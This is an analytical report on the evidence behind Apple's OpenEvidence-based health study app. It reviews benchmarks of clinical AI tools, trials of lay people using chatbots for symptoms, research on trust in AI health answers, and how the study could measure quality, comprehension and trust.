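OpenEvidence's position on MedQA seems inconsistent. In July, Nadler said the company would give researchers API access case by case, only if it could give them notes on how to test properly, and not for multiple-choice benchmarks. In September it announced Darwin, a model for especially difficult cases, and promoted it as the first AI to get a perfect score on MedQA, according to Fierce Healthcare. If contamination makes MedQA scores a poor guide to GPT and Gemini, they are probably a poor guide to Darwin too. Darwin's score may also have little bearing on the study app, because the model is a research preview for institutional partners and researchers, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*.

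Both sides of the dispute would prefer to measure what happens to patients. Oermann suggests large studies that follow the patients of doctors with and without access to LLMs. Nadler wants researchers to compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths across health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Ghassemi says there isn't yet enough evidence to claim that any of these tools improves patients' outcomes.

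### Potentially harmful recommendations

A tool can win most comparisons and still be dangerous if its few bad answers are very bad. Wu and colleagues, mainly at Stanford and Harvard, designed their benchmark to measure this danger. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had sent a written question to a specialist, and made 1,000 variants by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice.

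For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Specialists rated how far each action's benefits outweighed its harms, and how severe the harm could be. A system could fail by recommending something harmful (an error of commission) or by leaving out something the patient needed (an error of omission). Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

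Wu and colleagues tested 20 notable LLMs and four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. According to Palmer, the clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. Doximity said it had outranked OpenEvidence, but the researchers found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools. The figures estimate what could happen if someone followed the advice directly, and the study involved no patients.

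This is probably the best evidence in OpenEvidence's favour. The researchers wrote the test independently of the companies and kept most of the cases private. They released some sample cases before the clinical companies agreed to provide API access, but the systems scored very similarly on the public and private cases, and the researchers saw no sign that any system had memorised the samples.

More than 80% of the severe errors across all systems were omissions. If Apple's rewording removed something crucial from an answer, it would add an omission that this benchmark did not measure.

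All the systems also did worse on variants with small changes to the input, even though the right advice hadn't changed, but the clinical tools declined less. When the researchers added an instruction and an example to encourage complete answers, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse, though the clinical tools stayed ahead. Apple may well add its own instructions when it sends a question to OpenEvidence, and the published results don't show whether those would help or hurt.

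Even doctors don't always make good decisions when given good answers. In a randomised trial in the same paper, 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often ignored valuable suggestions and scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

### Judging urgency

*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the questions a member of the public might ask. The researchers tested triage, which means judging how urgently a person needs care and where to seek it. They reused the 60 patient descriptions from the test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer feature, and varied details such as demographics and context to produce 960 prompts.

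OpenEvidence recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 12.5% of emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. When a patient could safely have stayed at home, the two recommended more care than necessary about equally often: 68.0% of the time for OpenEvidence and 64.8% for ChatGPT Health. The ChatGPT Health figures come from an earlier test, and OpenAI may have improved its product since then.

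OpenEvidence did much better when descriptions included objective clinical data. It underestimated 25% of emergencies when given only symptoms, but none when given clinical data as well. Unnecessary referrals also fell, from 78.7% to 57.8%. This gives some support to Apple's idea of letting the app read HealthKit, although a resting heart rate from last week is much less informative than measurements taken during an emergency. The 12.5% figure may also be too low for participants who share only their symptoms.

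OpenEvidence declined to choose a level of urgency for 65 of the 960 prompts. All 65 gave symptoms but no data, and described patients who needed only routine care or could stay at home. A doctor can treat a refusal as a request for more information and get it, but a participant at home with a stomach ache might not know what to do next.

### Citations

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (2026), Lotan, Omar and colleagues checked whether the sources OpenEvidence cites exist. They gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated but found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

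This is an achievement, because LLMs writing without retrieved documents have often invented references. But Lotan and colleagues didn't test whether the articles supported OpenEvidence's claims, which is the harder problem. The NYU team didn't assess citation quality either. Feng's physicians rated OpenEvidence's sources highly, but they typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, so they can't have read many of them.

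The answers in the audit averaged about 33 citations each. Even a doctor is unlikely to open that many. In July OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which uses an LLM to give an answer a letter grade based partly on the design of the studies behind it. A grade would be far easier for the public to use than 33 links, but the LLM could get it wrong too. Apple hasn't said whether the study app includes EvidenceGrade.

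Good references don't rule out serious mistakes. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers who studied OpenEvidence's answers about medications found a dangerously high drug dose and cases where it had misread research, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). These examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. They are still a concern because looking up a dose is the sort of simple task for which doctors trust OpenEvidence most. Rodman told Spichak that he uses it for that and takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model.

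### Doctors' questions and lay users' answers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions that clinicians asked or wrote. HealthBench is the main exception, because some of its conversations involve members of the public. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a finding that standard benchmarks systematically under-represent patients' questions.

Doctors' questions are easier to answer in one important way, because the doctor has already worked out what to ask. One question in Feng's sample is about managing a biophysical profile score (a measure of a fetus's health) of 4 out of 10 when there is enough amniotic fluid. A pregnant participant might write that the scan "wasn't great" and ask whether to worry. OpenEvidence would then have to answer without the score or the fluid measurement, unless the app asked for them.

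The graders also judged whether an answer would be useful to a doctor. When a *Nature Medicine* reviewer pointed out that OpenEvidence isn't designed to communicate with patients, the researchers replied that they had scored "clarity for clinicians". This was the measure on which OpenEvidence did worst. If trained physicians found its answers disorganised, most lay users would probably find them even harder to follow, so Apple's technology has to rewrite them a lot. Nobody has published a test of whether the answers are still accurate and complete after that rewriting.

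## What happens when people without medical training use health chatbots?

A chatbot's medical knowledge helps only if the person describes the problem well enough and makes good use of the reply. The best test of whether people do this is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. In the trial, people using a chatbot were worse at working out what might be wrong than people using their normal sources, and no better at deciding where to seek care.

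### The Oxford trial

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online, chosen to resemble the national population. Each participant read up to two of ten descriptions of a patient and imagined having those symptoms at home. The conditions ranged from a common cold to pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The descriptions also included irrelevant details, such as diet and old illnesses, so participants had to pick out what mattered, as they would in real life.

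Participants then chose the service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named every medical condition they thought relevant. Three doctors had written the descriptions and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. The marking was fairly generous, because participants got credit for naming any condition on the doctors' combined list, however many wrong ones they added.

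The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used an LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ is the closest of the three to OpenEvidence because it uses retrieval-augmented generation, though it searched the open internet rather than a library of journals. The control group could use any source they liked, and most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

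The researchers also gave the full descriptions to the models directly, with no participant in between, and checked how often a relevant condition came up when participants did the talking:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right service when given the full description |
|---|---|---|---|
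| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. Participants using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right service less than 44.2% of the time. Press reports usually quote the figures for naming a condition, 95% and 35%. The models did worse at choosing a service, often getting the urgency wrong even when they had all the facts.

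The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if chatbot users succeeded at most 34.5% of the time, the control group's rate was at most about 48%. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports a rate of more than 40%. The control group was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions on the doctors' lists. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, describes the chatbots as "no better than Google", which is accurate for choosing a service but overstates how well chatbot users did at naming the condition.

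The four groups did about equally well at choosing a service, with 43.0% of all responses correct, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. All four tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the exam-style benchmark in the dispute over OpenEvidence. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and struggled with different scenarios than people did. So a high MedQA score for OpenEvidence or any of its rivals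 is a poor predictor of how well a participant in Apple's study would do with it.

### Where the information got lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In one, a participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

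For example, two participants who were given the scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark room and taking ordinary painkillers. The other wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

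The two messages differed in a medically important way, although Bean and colleagues present them as very similar messages that received opposite advice. A severe headache that starts suddenly is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, and the first participant had read about the sudden onset but left it out, perhaps without realising that it was important. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, which GPT-4o did not do. Its advice was poor even for the symptoms the participant did report, since a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

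Participants often didn't use the chatbots' correct suggestions. Averaged over the three models, about 69% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers did. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, participants used a correct suggestion only about half the time. This second drop, of at least 34 percentage points, is larger than the first, from 95% to 69%.

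The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions, although the gap between them and the Llama 3 users could be due to chance. Command R+'s use of retrieval may have slightly improved the conversations without helping people choose the right conditions.

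The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave a participant in Britain part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants recovered from errors like these. In a conversation about renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant guided it to the right conclusion.

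ABC News, in its report on Apple's launch, gives a different explanation from Bean and colleagues, saying that people do badly "when trying to understand dense guidance". Bean and colleagues didn't measure how dense or readable the replies were. They point to missing information, inconsistent replies and correct suggestions that participants didn't take up. ABC may be partly right about the last of these, as a long or cluttered reply could make the correct suggestion easy to miss. But the two participants with headaches got short, clear replies, and the reply to the first was dangerous.

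Apple's plain-language rewording might solve most of the problem of dense text, but the Oxford evidence suggests that the app would also need to get the important facts from people and help them choose between several possible explanations.

### Newer models, and chatbots that ask questions

The three models were among the best available in autumn 2024 but were old by the time the paper came out. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it had since phased out the version in the trial. It said its current models were significantly better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, doubts that more medical knowledge would have changed much. He told *Science News* that the models were already very accurate, that their accuracy would be hard to improve, and that "the problem was interaction with people".

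Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates AI for medicine, also criticizes the study in The Star because its participants asked about invented patients, and people may talk differently about their own health. Someone with a real headache knows whether it came on suddenly without having to remember it from a page. They may also be frightened, which could make them describe it more fully or less clearly.

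A much larger experiment by Google researchers addresses that criticism and part of the Oxford problem. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) invited Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the chatbot. The first let the user guide the conversation, much as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, using either the standard questions that doctors learn to ask or questions the model chose.

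At the end, the chatbot listed possible diagnoses. If a participant had seen a clinician about the symptoms and reported the diagnosis, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five. The four versions that interviewed users were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let users lead, and each of the four was more accurate than that version. Accuracy was 77.5% when the questions came from medical training and 72.1% when they came from the model, which was not a clear difference.

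The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. That comparison is a bit unfair to the clinicians, who couldn't ask their own questions.

Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis, and they may differ from people who never saw a clinician. The researchers found only small differences in age, sex and type of illness. They also tested the system on 1,509 people from a general US survey panel. It included the correct diagnosis in its top five 72.6% of the time for this group, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit users.

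SymptomAI reduces the first loss seen in the Oxford trial, incomplete information from participants, by asking them questions. The study didn't measure the second, which occurs after the chatbot has mentioned the right condition, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list and not what participants concluded from it. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford drop largely to incomplete information, but judging by the Oxford figures, people seem to have lost at least as much at the second stage.

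People also seem to like it when a chatbot asks them questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary model with Wayfinding AI, a version that asks for context before it answers. The 130 participants, who brought real health questions, preferred Wayfinding AI and found it more helpful and efficient. This is encouraging, since the extra questions might have driven people away, but a preference isn't evidence that the participants understood more.

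*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical benchmarks skip the hardest part, which is turning a patient's worry into a well-defined case. It calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". Its own tests, on models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, score whether the model asks the key questions first and corrects an unsafe plan the patient already has in mind. These are the right behaviours to test, but like SymptomAI, the tests examine only what the model does. A 2026 model could pass them all while its users still picked the wrong suggestion. Finding out whether this happens would require repeating the Oxford trial with current models.

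### Can people tell a good answer from a bad one?

They probably don't do very well, judging by three small experiments in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025). Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers as high for 56% and low for 44%.

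In one experiment, about 100 people without medical expertise rated answers from doctors and AI without knowing the source of each. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. Average trustworthiness ratings on a five-point scale were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85, respectively. Participants said they were about equally likely to follow the advice in all three cases.

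They also rated their understanding of the inaccurate answers at 4.48 out of five, close to the 4.58 for the accurate ones and above the 3.97 for the doctors' answers. This is a problem for any study that measures comprehension by asking people whether they understood, because a reader can follow a wrong answer and feel well informed.

In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

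Some of the "low accuracy" answers were doubtful or incomplete rather than wrong, because an answer got that label even if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The doctors' answers came from a web forum, and some were curt and full of typing errors, which may explain why people liked them less. GPT-3 is also several generations old. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably better written, so there is little reason to think that readers have become better at spotting them.

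The Oxford trial also shows that people can trust chatbots that don't improve their answers. Participants who used GPT-4o did worse than the control group on one question and no better on the other, yet afterwards they were more likely to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

People can also err by doubting good advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults accurate advice about eating eggs with high cholesterol and about chest discomfort. Half the participants saw advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room for chest discomfort, and the rest saw advice that didn't, such as treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants found the expected advice more credible, and the difference was larger for chest discomfort,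 where more was at stake. So people seem to judge medical advice partly by whether it matches what they already think, which can mislead them when they are wrong.

### Citations, tone and a doctor's name

The links beside the study app's answers may affect how much readers trust those answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested how signals of reliability affect trust in a chatbot, with 5,151 participants. Each saw a correct or incorrect answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either alone or with a signal such as a list of sources, a confidence label or a percentage. They rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated both again.

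Sources and confidence signals each had a small effect on people's first ratings. The effect vanished in the second ratings, which people gave after learning whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever signal came with them. The first ratings are closer to real life, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash isn't told a minute later whether the answer was right.

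The team also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some read it as the probability that the answer is correct, others as the share of the answer that is correct. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked everything, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Confidence figures meant to encourage users to check answers could therefore discourage them from checking.

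Links only help people judge an answer if they follow them. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which sources made people more confident in their answers, and those who checked the sources got better at telling when to rely on the AI. Other studies they review found that people often don't click. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* similarly draws on credibility research, which suggests that people short of time judge by surface cues, including whether a source is present.

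People's trust in health advice can depend on who appears to give it. In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants trusted accurate AI answers more when a label credited them to a doctor, but the label made no difference to their trust in inaccurate answers. With only about 100 people divided between three labels, this result could easily be due to chance. Landrum's team had far more participants and found that the same advice was more credible from a human nurse than from ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" described as specially trained for health care. Whether the advice was intuitive mattered about as much as who gave it, and sometimes more. People sceptical of medicine in general rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent.

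Readers may not notice the label. In an experiment with 828 people who read statements about nutrition, *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* found that participants often overlooked the source and that those who noticed it rarely changed their judgement.

There is less evidence on tone. Respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) said that clear explanations and an objective tone raised their trust in AI answers. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) found that people in urban India judged a chatbot partly by whether it talked like their own doctor and ended with a treatment. When one chatbot recommended rest, a participant objected, "We can take rest by ourselves." Another thought antibiotics would help even with a viral illness, which they don't. Optimizing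 a chatbot for high ratings from these users could therefore make its advice worse.

Chatbot design may be able to increase people's trust in correct answers while reducing their trust in incorrect ones, which would count as appropriate trust. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) studied community health workers in India, who have some training and so aren't lay users. On fairly clear-cut cases, they followed 84.7% of the chatbots' correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones. With a version framed around the health department, they followed 90.5% of the correct answers and only 9.1% of the incorrect ones. The researchers think this interface worked by slowing people down. Such a large difference in a single study needs to be replicated, preferably with patients.

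### Do personal data help?

The triage test of OpenEvidence by Jia and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that personal data could make a chatbot's answers more accurate, but the test used the kind of measurements a clinic takes.

The Fitbit study used data closer to what an iPhone or a watch collects. Breda and colleagues compared more than 500,000 days of readings from participants' devices with the diagnoses the chatbot had suggested. Among 1,546 people with a probable respiratory infection, measures such as night-time heart rate and time spent awake changed in the days before people consulted the chatbot. The association was especially strong for influenza.

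Wearable data contain information about some illnesses, but the researchers used the readings to study illness across the whole group and only suggest that a future version could use them to inform a diagnosis. The illnesses in this analysis were also the chatbot's top suggestions, not confirmed diagnoses. The strongest signals came from acute infections, where people usually already know they are ill, so a rise in heart rate may add little to the symptoms they can report, such as a fever and a cough.

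Personal data could make a chatbot's answers more accurate without making them easier to understand. Health readings could fill in some of what the Oxford participants forgot to type, but a phone doesn't record that a headache came on suddenly. None of these experiments tested whether people understand the same advice better when it includes their own readings.

### What people do afterwards

Most of this research measures only what people say they would do. The Oxford participants chose a service for an imaginary patient, and participants in Shekar's study rated how likely they would be to follow advice that someone else had asked for. Neither study tested whether people would follow through if they had to pay for an ambulance or take a morning off work to see a doctor.

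Surveys get closer to real decisions. Gallup, for example, asked people whether AI information had led them to skip a medical visit. But people may misremember why they skipped a visit, and some may have been right to skip it. Breda and colleagues cite research in which a rise in online searches for a symptom predicted fewer outpatient visits for it. This is consistent with people using what they read to decide against an appointment, but the correlation can't show that the searches caused the decline.

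Older research on search engines also suggests that health chatbots could both help and harm patients. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that web searches sometimes improved patients' knowledge and encouraged them to take a more active part in consultations, but could also rank severe, unlikely conditions first and make people more anxious. Patients often still treated the doctor as the main authority. Chatbots may weaken that habit because they give one coherent reply tailored to the person instead of a page of conflicting links.

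The Fitbit researchers followed up after two weeks to ask people whether a clinician had given them a diagnosis, and used the replies to judge the chatbot's accuracy. To learn whether its advice had changed anyone's decision to seek care, they would have needed a comparison group that described similar symptoms but got no advice.

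## What can the study show, and what can it not?

Apple's study could fill some gaps in the earlier experiments. Its participants will ask about their own health instead of an imaginary patient's, and they will have time to act on what they read. How much Apple learns depends on what it measures and which groups it compares, and it has published little about either.

### The design so far

Participants do everything through the study app, including rating answers and completing surveys. ABC News calls the surveys "occasional", but Technopolis News and Quasim (2026), in *Can AI answer your health questions?*, both report that they are monthly and that the study will run for more than 12 months. Quasim adds that the app operates separately from Apple Intelligence and Siri. According to Apple's release, participants choose whether to share their survey responses and HealthKit data, so both will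 probably have gaps.

The release doesn't mention a control group, random assignment, an ethics board, a public registration or a plan to publish the results. According to the release, people can download the app to learn more before they choose to enrol, so participants may see details there that the release leaves out. Sumbul Desai says in the release that the findings will "help advance the broader scientific conversation". This suggests Apple intends to publish something, as it did after the Apple Heart Study, but doesn't commit Apple to particular results or a date.

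More information is public about the Apple Health Study, an earlier, separate project on how device data relate to health. Apple (2025) named Brigham and Women's Hospital as its academic partner and said participants had to complete an informed consent process. Veeva's *Apple Health Study*, a page in a directory of clinical studies, gives a public registration number and lists the study as observational. The new study may also have a registration and an ethics board, though the release mentions neither.

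Registration lets researchers record their main outcomes before they see any results. With four aims, regular surveys and dozens of possible subgroups, Apple could easily make hundreds of comparisons. At the usual statistical threshold, about one in 20 comparisons between groups that don't really differ will appear to show a difference. Across 20 independent comparisons of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If Apple had named its main outcomes in advance, readers could tell whether a favourable result was for one of those outcomes or turned up among many other comparisons.

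### Are the answers any good?

Ratings can't catch mistakes that participants don't notice, so Apple would need clinicians to grade the answers.

Grading the app's answers would be quite affordable because clinicians could check a random sample. If 200,000 participants each asked two questions a month, the app would produce 4.8 million answers in a year, of which clinicians could grade 2,000. If 10% of those were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. The grading would take 500 hours if three clinicians each spent five minutes on each sampled answer.

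A random sample of that size is much less useful for finding rare, dangerous errors. Even if the clinicians found no dangerous answers among the 2,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15% (by a rule of thumb, the upper limit for zero events in *n* trials is about 3/*n*). In 4.8 million answers, that would be 7,200 dangerous ones. Apple could have clinicians grade extra answers on topics where danger is more likely, such as chest pain or drug doses. It would still need the random sample, because some questions that seem harmless will get dangerous answers.

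An answer can also fit what someone typed but not their actual medical problem. In the Oxford trial, one participant didn't mention that their headache had started suddenly, and a clinician who saw only that message couldn't have known that. To find such cases, Apple would have to ask participants later what the problem turned out to be, as the Google researchers did with Fitbit users.

The ratings could become more useful if Apple compared them with clinicians' grades. If participants gave right answers an average of 4.5 stars and wrong ones 4.4, Apple would know not to use stars to measure quality. If the gap were much larger for some topics, Apple could use low ratings on those topics to find answers that need checking.

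### Do people understand them?

Shekar and colleagues found that readers can feel well informed by a wrong answer, so Apple would need to test comprehension with questions that have right answers.

For example, the app might tell someone that a cough usually clears up within three weeks, but that they should see a doctor if it lasts longer and get help the same day if they cough up blood. A good test question would be, "You have had the cough for ten days and notice some blood. According to the app's answer, what should you do?" Someone who remembered only the three weeks would choose to wait. This is a better test than asking how long a cough usually lasts, because the participant has to apply the advice to a case.

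The scores need to be corrected for guessing and for what people already knew. If a question has four options and 70% of participants choose the right one, some of them guessed. Assuming that everyone who didn't know the answer picked at random, the share who knew it is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 60%. Many people also know already that coughing up blood is serious, so Apple could put the same question to a similar group that hadn't read the app's answer. If 55% of that group chose correctly, reading the answer raised the score by only 15 percentage points.

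Because participants choose their own questions, the app will write a huge number of different answers, and each would need its own test. Apple could have an LLM draft the test questions and ask clinicians to check a sample of them. Or it could use the surveys to show everyone the same few answers, which would make the scores easier to compare but would test people on subjects they may not care about. Participants who expect a test may also read more carefully than usual, so Apple would do better to test them without warning on only a few randomly chosen answers.

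Understanding an AI's answer helps people only if the answer is correct. Someone who understands an answer that gives the wrong dose is in more danger than someone who is confused by it and asks a pharmacist. Apple would therefore need to analyze comprehension separately for answers that clinicians judged right and answers they judged wrong.

### Do people trust the right answers?

A single trust score can't show whether people trust AI answers "appropriately", as John Brownstein put it to ABC News. That takes two rates:

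- the share of right answers that a person accepts, which should be high
- the share of wrong answers that a person accepts, which should be low

In an invented example, the app gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The table compares three users:

| | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 855 (95%) | 80 (80%) | 93.5% |
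| Careful user | 810 (90%) | 20 (20%) | 83.0% |
| User who accepts everything | 900 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 100% |

The trusting user accepts 93.5% of the app's answers, close to the 90% that are right, but this includes 80% of the wrong ones. The careful user has a lower overall trust score and catches four times as many errors, but also rejects 45 more right answers. If Apple measured only overall trust, a change to the app that turned careful users into trusting ones would look like an improvement.

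Counting each user's mistakes doesn't solve the problem either. The trusting user makes 125 (45 right answers rejected and 80 wrong ones accepted), the careful user makes 110, and the user who accepts everything makes only 100, because wrong answers are rare. But accepting a wrong answer about chest pain is usually much worse than rejecting a right one. If each wrong answer accepted counts as five mistakes, the totals become 445, 190 and 500, respectively. The factor of five is arbitrary, and the real one would vary between a question about heartburn and one about insulin.

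Apple can't calculate either rate until clinicians have decided which answers are wrong, so it has to measure quality before it can measure trust. If clinicians graded 2,000 answers to different people and 10% were wrong, there would be 200 wrong answers. The margin of error on the trusting user's 80% would then be about 5.5 points, compared with one point for the rate on right answers. As the app improves, clinicians will have to grade more answers to find the same number of errors.

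Apple can't ethically give sick people wrong advice on purpose to create more errors. It could instead put some wrong answers about invented patients in a survey and correct them afterwards. This would give the researchers as many errors as they wanted, though people may be less careful when it isn't their own health.

Apple would also have to decide what counts as accepting an answer. Asking what the person plans to do, with options such as acting on the answer, checking it with someone first or ignoring it, would be better than relying on a star rating, because people can like an answer and still check it. Someone who checks a wrong answer with a pharmacist hasn't accepted it, even if they found it convincing.

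### What do people do next?

Apple's release lists "everyday health actions" among what the study will examine. ICT&health describes this aim more ambitiously, as finding out whether conversations with the app influence people's behaviour. Apple could record actions by following up with participants, but to show that the conversations influenced those actions, it would also need to know what participants would have done without the app.

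If 10,000 participants asked about a new symptom and 3,000 of them saw a doctor within two weeks, that figure alone wouldn't show whether the app affected visits. If 3,500 out of 10,000 similar people without the app saw a doctor, the app would have reduced visits by five percentage points. The 500 missing visits might all have been unnecessary, or 20 of them might have been for something serious. Brownstein warned ABC News that confusing or incomplete information can create "false reassurance or delay care", and people who stay at home because of false reassurance may not know that anything went wrong. So Apple would need clinicians to judge who should have seen a doctor, and then compare visits separately among those who needed one and those who didn't.

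If participants share their activity and sleep data through HealthKit, Apple can see whether they exercised more after reading an answer about exercise, without relying on their memories. Apple can learn much less from these data about whether someone saw a doctor or stopped taking a medicine, so it would have to ask. Asking soon would help, because a person who looked up a rash on the 2nd may not remember on the 30th why they decided to leave it alone.

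Before-and-after measurements can be misleading here, even when the devices are accurate. A person's resting heart rate might drift between 66 and 74 beats per minute for no particular reason. They are more likely to ask how to lower it when it reads 74, and a month later it will probably be lower whatever they do. This is called regression to the mean. Averaged over thousands of participants, the fall could look like proof that the app's advice works. A comparison group with equally high readings would show the same fall without the advice.

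The same problem limits what the study can show about doctor's appointments. People who use the app to prepare may be people who always prepare, so if their appointments go well, the app may not be the reason.

### Why 200,000 people can still give a wrong answer

The study's size is impressive, but it protects only against chance. Adding more people of the same kind does nothing to remove selection bias.

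For example, 200,000 people might use the app and 20,000 of them might answer a survey about it. Suppose 80% of those who answer trust the app, but only 60% of the 180,000 who don't answer trust it. Apple can't see the second figure. The survey's margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so Apple could report that between 79.4% and 80.6% of users trust the app. The true figure is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 60%, or 62%. The survey's estimate is 18 points too high, roughly 30 times its margin of error.

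The size of the error follows a simple formula:

error = share who don't answer × (trust among those who answer − trust among those who don't)

Here the error is 0.9 × 20 points, or 18 points. The formula doesn't include the number of participants, so with two million users and 200,000 replies, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.2 points but the survey would still be wrong by 18. Getting half the users to answer would cut the error to 10 points if the gap between the two groups stayed the same. A random sample of 500 users, all of whom answered, would usually come within about four points of the truth. Apple might learn more by choosing a few thousand participants at random and working hard to get their replies than by sending everyone another survey.

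Because the study lasts more than a year, people will also drop out, and this can create a trend where none exists. Suppose that 60% of participants trust the app at the start and nobody ever changes their mind. Each month, 5% of those who trust it stop answering the surveys, compared with 15% of those who don't. A chart of the monthly results would show trust rising steadily from 60% to 85% after 12 months. Apple could avoid this mistake by comparing each person's answers only with their own earlier ones, and by asking people who drop out why they did.

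The study's entry rules already limit who can take part. Participants need a recent iPhone, so they are probably richer on average than other Americans, and therefore more likely to use chatbots for health already. The minimum age of 21 excludes the youngest adults, who belong to the age group that uses chatbots for health the most. The study will probably also have too few people over 65, who tend to have more illnesses and take more medicines.

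Participants also choose whether to join, and people who distrust AI or don't want Apple to have their health questions are unlikely to download the app. Average trust is therefore probably higher in the study than among the public. Comprehension may also be too high, if the volunteers are better educated and more used to reading about health. Some measures could instead be too low, because people with a long-standing illness may be especially keen to join and harder to please, since they know a lot about their condition.

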